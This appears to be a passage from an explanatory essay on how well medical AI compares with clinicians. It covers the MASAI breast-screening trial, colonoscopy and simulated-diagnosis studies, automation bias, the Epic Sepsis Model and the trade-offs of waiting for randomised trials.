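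In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) checked whether researchers' claims matched their evidence. They found only two published randomised trials, along with 81 non-randomised comparisons. Nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and six of those tested the AI in a working clinic. Half of the comparisons involved four experts or fewer. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 at high risk of bias, yet 61 abstracts described AI as at least comparable to clinicians. None of the 23 abstracts that called it superior mentioned a need for prospective trials.

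In one of the two randomised trials, an AI platform for cataracts was less accurate in practice than in earlier testing. The trial enrolled 350 children at eye clinics in China and compared the platform with senior consultants. The platform's diagnoses were 87 per cent accurate, down from 98 per cent in an earlier non-randomised test, while the consultants' were 99 per cent accurate. The platform's treatment recommendations were 71 per cent accurate, down from 93 per cent. It took 2.8 minutes, compared with 8.5 for the consultants. Patients were slightly more satisfied with the platform despite its lower accuracy, so user satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

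Kachmar and colleagues cite two audits from 2022 that found similar weaknesses. In Yu and colleagues' review, 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data. Jayakumar and colleagues audited systematic reviews of diagnostic AI and found that more than half of the studies in those reviews had a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection. The reviewers had also applied QUADAS-2 inconsistently, so the conflicting ratings of caries studies are not unusual.

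### What has improved

Some fields still have few studies that compare AI directly with clinicians. *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning*, a 2025 review, could pool only three studies that compared AI with experts. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, a 2026 review of AI for tears in the wall of the aorta, found four, which included 13 clinicians in total. The networks found 93 per cent of the tears on outside data (confidence interval 86 to 97), and the clinicians found 79 per cent (65 to 89). Testing on outside data is an improvement on most of the studies from 2019, but 13 clinicians are a small sample.

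More researchers now test clinicians who are using AI. *Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics*, a 2023 meta-analysis, pooled 25 such studies. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 83 to 88 per cent and specificity from 86 to 88 per cent. In the Manchester caries trial, the dentists with AI also had higher sensitivity, but their specificity was lower.

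Randomised trials have improved the most. In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes two trials that measured how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In the trial of 685 patients, they found one in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI and 40.4 per cent without it. In the trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent. The gain in the smaller trial was mostly in adenomas under 10 millimetres. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed bowel cancer, so the value of finding more small adenomas is uncertain, as is the value of finding more enamel lesions.

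### What the Swedish breast-screening trial measured

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

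*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table combines them with earlier results. The recall and false positive rates come from the first 80,033 women.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
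| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round. The researchers counted these cancers, so they could include tumours that neither the program nor any radiologist had seen on the mammogram. A caries study that uses dentists' labels has no such check. A dental equivalent would follow the "sound" surfaces for a few years and count those that turned out to be decayed.

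*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of what appears to be the same program as in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. A test that counted only the cancers radiologists had found would therefore have shown clear improvement, although the newer version was no better at detecting the cancers they had missed.

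### Did AI reduce missed cancers?

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. This 12 per cent difference could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, which here meant ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The result narrowly met that standard.

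The trial did show that AI support finds more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 338 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had about 65 more diagnosed cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain some of the excess. The rest must be tumours that would otherwise have been found later, for example at the next screening, or that would never have caused harm. Finding and treating the latter is called overdiagnosis.

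An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should turn up in that group afterwards.

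An accuracy study could not have raised this question, because it has no comparison group to show how many cancers to expect. It also leaves out how radiologists respond to the program, which MASAI included because the radiologists made the final decisions. Overall accuracy is also nearly useless in screening. About 0.8 per cent of the women in the AI group had a diagnosed cancer, so calling every woman healthy would have been 99.2 per cent accurate, compared with about 98.4 per cent for the actual screening.

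MASAI tested one program in one country's screening service. The European panel also cites two non-randomised studies elsewhere, in which detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024) describes a second randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, which uses AI to pick out the 6.9 per cent of women with normal mammograms who seem most at risk. Half of those who agree to take part get an MRI scan. The main outcome will be the number of advanced cancers within 27 months, which is closer to what matters to patients than the number of cancers detected.

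### What simulated cases can establish

AI's lead over doctors was much larger in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

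Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a system that starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. The physicians worked the same way. Another language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) had the case file and answered questions. If someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, this model made up a plausible result.

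The study shows that the AI was far better than generalists at choosing what to ask and interpreting the answers when both could get the same information. Its lead was too large to be due to chance, and although it shrank from 47 to 33 percentage points on the emergency cases, it was still large.

We can't tell from the score on the hard cases how often the system would raise false alarms, because the journal publishes cases that teach something, and each one ends in a diagnosis. Doctors also see people with nothing seriously wrong, whom an AI might send for unnecessary tests. Real patients forget symptoms and contradict themselves, and their test results may arrive late or not at all.

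The physicians were not specialists working together, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out. A hospital would normally give such cases to specialists, so the 36 per cent is a poor estimate of how often patients with these diseases get the right diagnosis. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

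Another study in *Science*, published earlier in 2026, raised the same issues. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but called the first line of its press release too optimistic. According to that line, AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, but the task was to give a second opinion on possible diagnoses, away from the patient.

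Scores on simulated cases also depend on which step the researchers grade. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2026 test of 21 language models on 29 cases. All of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but they did poorly at listing the other diseases a doctor should consider. Calling these models "over 90 per cent accurate" therefore describes only their final diagnoses.

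### When clinicians trust AI too much

A clinician who hears that a program is 95 per cent accurate has good reason to check it less. Checking less does harm if the program is less accurate locally and the clinician has no way to notice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

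The first two columns of figures show how often the radiologists chose the right grade. The last two are calculated from these and show the expected results if the AI were right 95 or 80 per cent of the time and the radiologists still trusted it as much.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall, AI right 95% of the time | Overall, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
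| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 77% | 68% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78% | 70% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80% | 75% |

If the AI's accuracy fell by 15 points at a new hospital, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 9 per cent more of their cases wrong, and the very experienced ones about 5 or 6 per cent more. These estimates are rough because the decisions in the experiment had no consequences for patients, and because the simulated AI, which got 30 per cent of its later suggestions wrong, was much less reliable than the systems in clinical use.

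AI can also mislead clinicians by leaving disease unmarked. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this does not mean AI support lowers sensitivity overall. In MASAI, sensitivity rose with AI support. But the fall in this experiment fits the drop in dentists' sensitivity with AI in Amsterdam.

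Warning clinicians about AI errors may not be enough to stop those errors from misleading them. In a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when they think it comes from a person. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, it did about equal harm.

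Long-term reliance on AI could weaken clinicians' skills. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, since the study was not randomised. If the loss of skill is real, a clinic that stops using a disappointing program may not immediately return to its earlier performance.

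### When clinicians trust AI too little

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions. The trial did not test these explanations, and physicians might do better with newer models.

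*Augmentation or erosion* suggests why AI has helped more with images than with written cases. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. Checking a well-written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one, so a physician can't easily tell good advice from bad. This is a hypothesis. If it is right, caries detectors have an advantage because a dentist can look again at the marked surface, though a second look helps less when the decay is too faint for the dentist to judge.

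Visible errors can also make clinicians distrust a good program, especially where disease is rare. In the first MASAI analysis, 2.2 per cent of the women in the AI group were recalled and 0.6 per cent had a cancer found at screening. About seven in ten recalls were therefore false alarms, even though screening with AI found more cancers than standard screening. A clinician who thought "98.5 per cent specificity" meant that nearly every alarm was real would conclude that the AI was faulty.

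False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so experience alone is a poor way to judge a program. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, had both problems. An independent test on 38,455 hospital stays found a sensitivity of 33 per cent, a specificity of 83 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those and missed 44, and it also raised about 160 false alarms. Staff would soon have noticed that most alerts were false, but they could not have worked out from their own patients what share of cases the model missed.

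Many AI programs produce explanations after making a prediction, and these do not show how the program reached its result. They can make clinicians trust the output more without helping them tell whether it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes that hospitals instead record how often clinicians overrule the AI and regularly test clinicians without it. These records would show whether clinicians accept or reject nearly all of its results, but nobody has yet tested whether keeping them makes care safer.

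Clinicians also have legal reasons for caution, because they may be liable if they follow an AI program's wrong advice or reject its correct advice. In September 2026 the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. He advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. The program's accuracy figure would be a weak reason on its own, because it doesn't show whether the program is right about a particular patient.

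### What regulators and buyers rely on

Regulators use sensitivity and specificity, and these measures can be meaningful when a test is well designed. For an autonomous program that detects diabetic eye disease, the developers and the FDA set the required results in advance, so the developers could not choose a flattering cut-off or measure afterwards. The program then had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent in a prospective study of 900 people with diabetes. But a program can meet such targets without evidence that patients keep more of their sight, just as a caries detector can get clearance without evidence that it improves treatment.

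Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. In Sweden, many regions have begun to introduce AI-supported mammography with evidence from a large trial, MASAI. Lund University reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, considers it fairly easy to start, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. This ease makes local checks more important, because a region could be using the software long before it knows how well it works there.

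A program can also be accurate at the wrong task. Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using data from 49,618 patients at a US hospital. The algorithm predicted costs well, which its developers treated as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation with a direct measure of illness, their share of those chosen for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the accuracy figure would have missed the problem, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

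### What waiting for trials costs

The argument against waiting is that patients already suffer from mistakes that AI might prevent. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results early in 2026. If its detection rates held elsewhere, a service that screened a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers annually with AI support. Delay also leaves radiologists with reading that AI could have spared them, and many screening services are short of radiologists (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025).

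The harm from waiting is still hard to measure. Not all of the 1,400 extra cancers would have become dangerous, and the trial's best estimate is only about 200 fewer interval cancers per million women, with possibly no reduction at all. Waiting also avoids harm when a program turns out to be poor, as the sepsis model did. By the time a long trial ends, the developer may have replaced the version tested. This is a real objection to requiring a new five-year trial for every update, though a shorter comparison of the old and new versions could be enough for many updates.

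Health services can start using an AI program while they are still testing it, rather than waiting years. Half of the women in MASAI received AI-supported screening, and an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that detection had fallen. Hospitals can also introduce a program in stages, starting in a random order. Four US stroke centres did this with a program that detects blocked arteries in the brain and alerts the treatment team. Every centre eventually got the program, and the researchers could still estimate that it brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes.

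How much evidence a clinic should require before using a program depends partly on what happens after a false alarm. In breast screening, a woman has further tests before anyone treats her for cancer. But a dentist may drill at the same appointment, so evidence about treatment decisions matters more for caries detectors.
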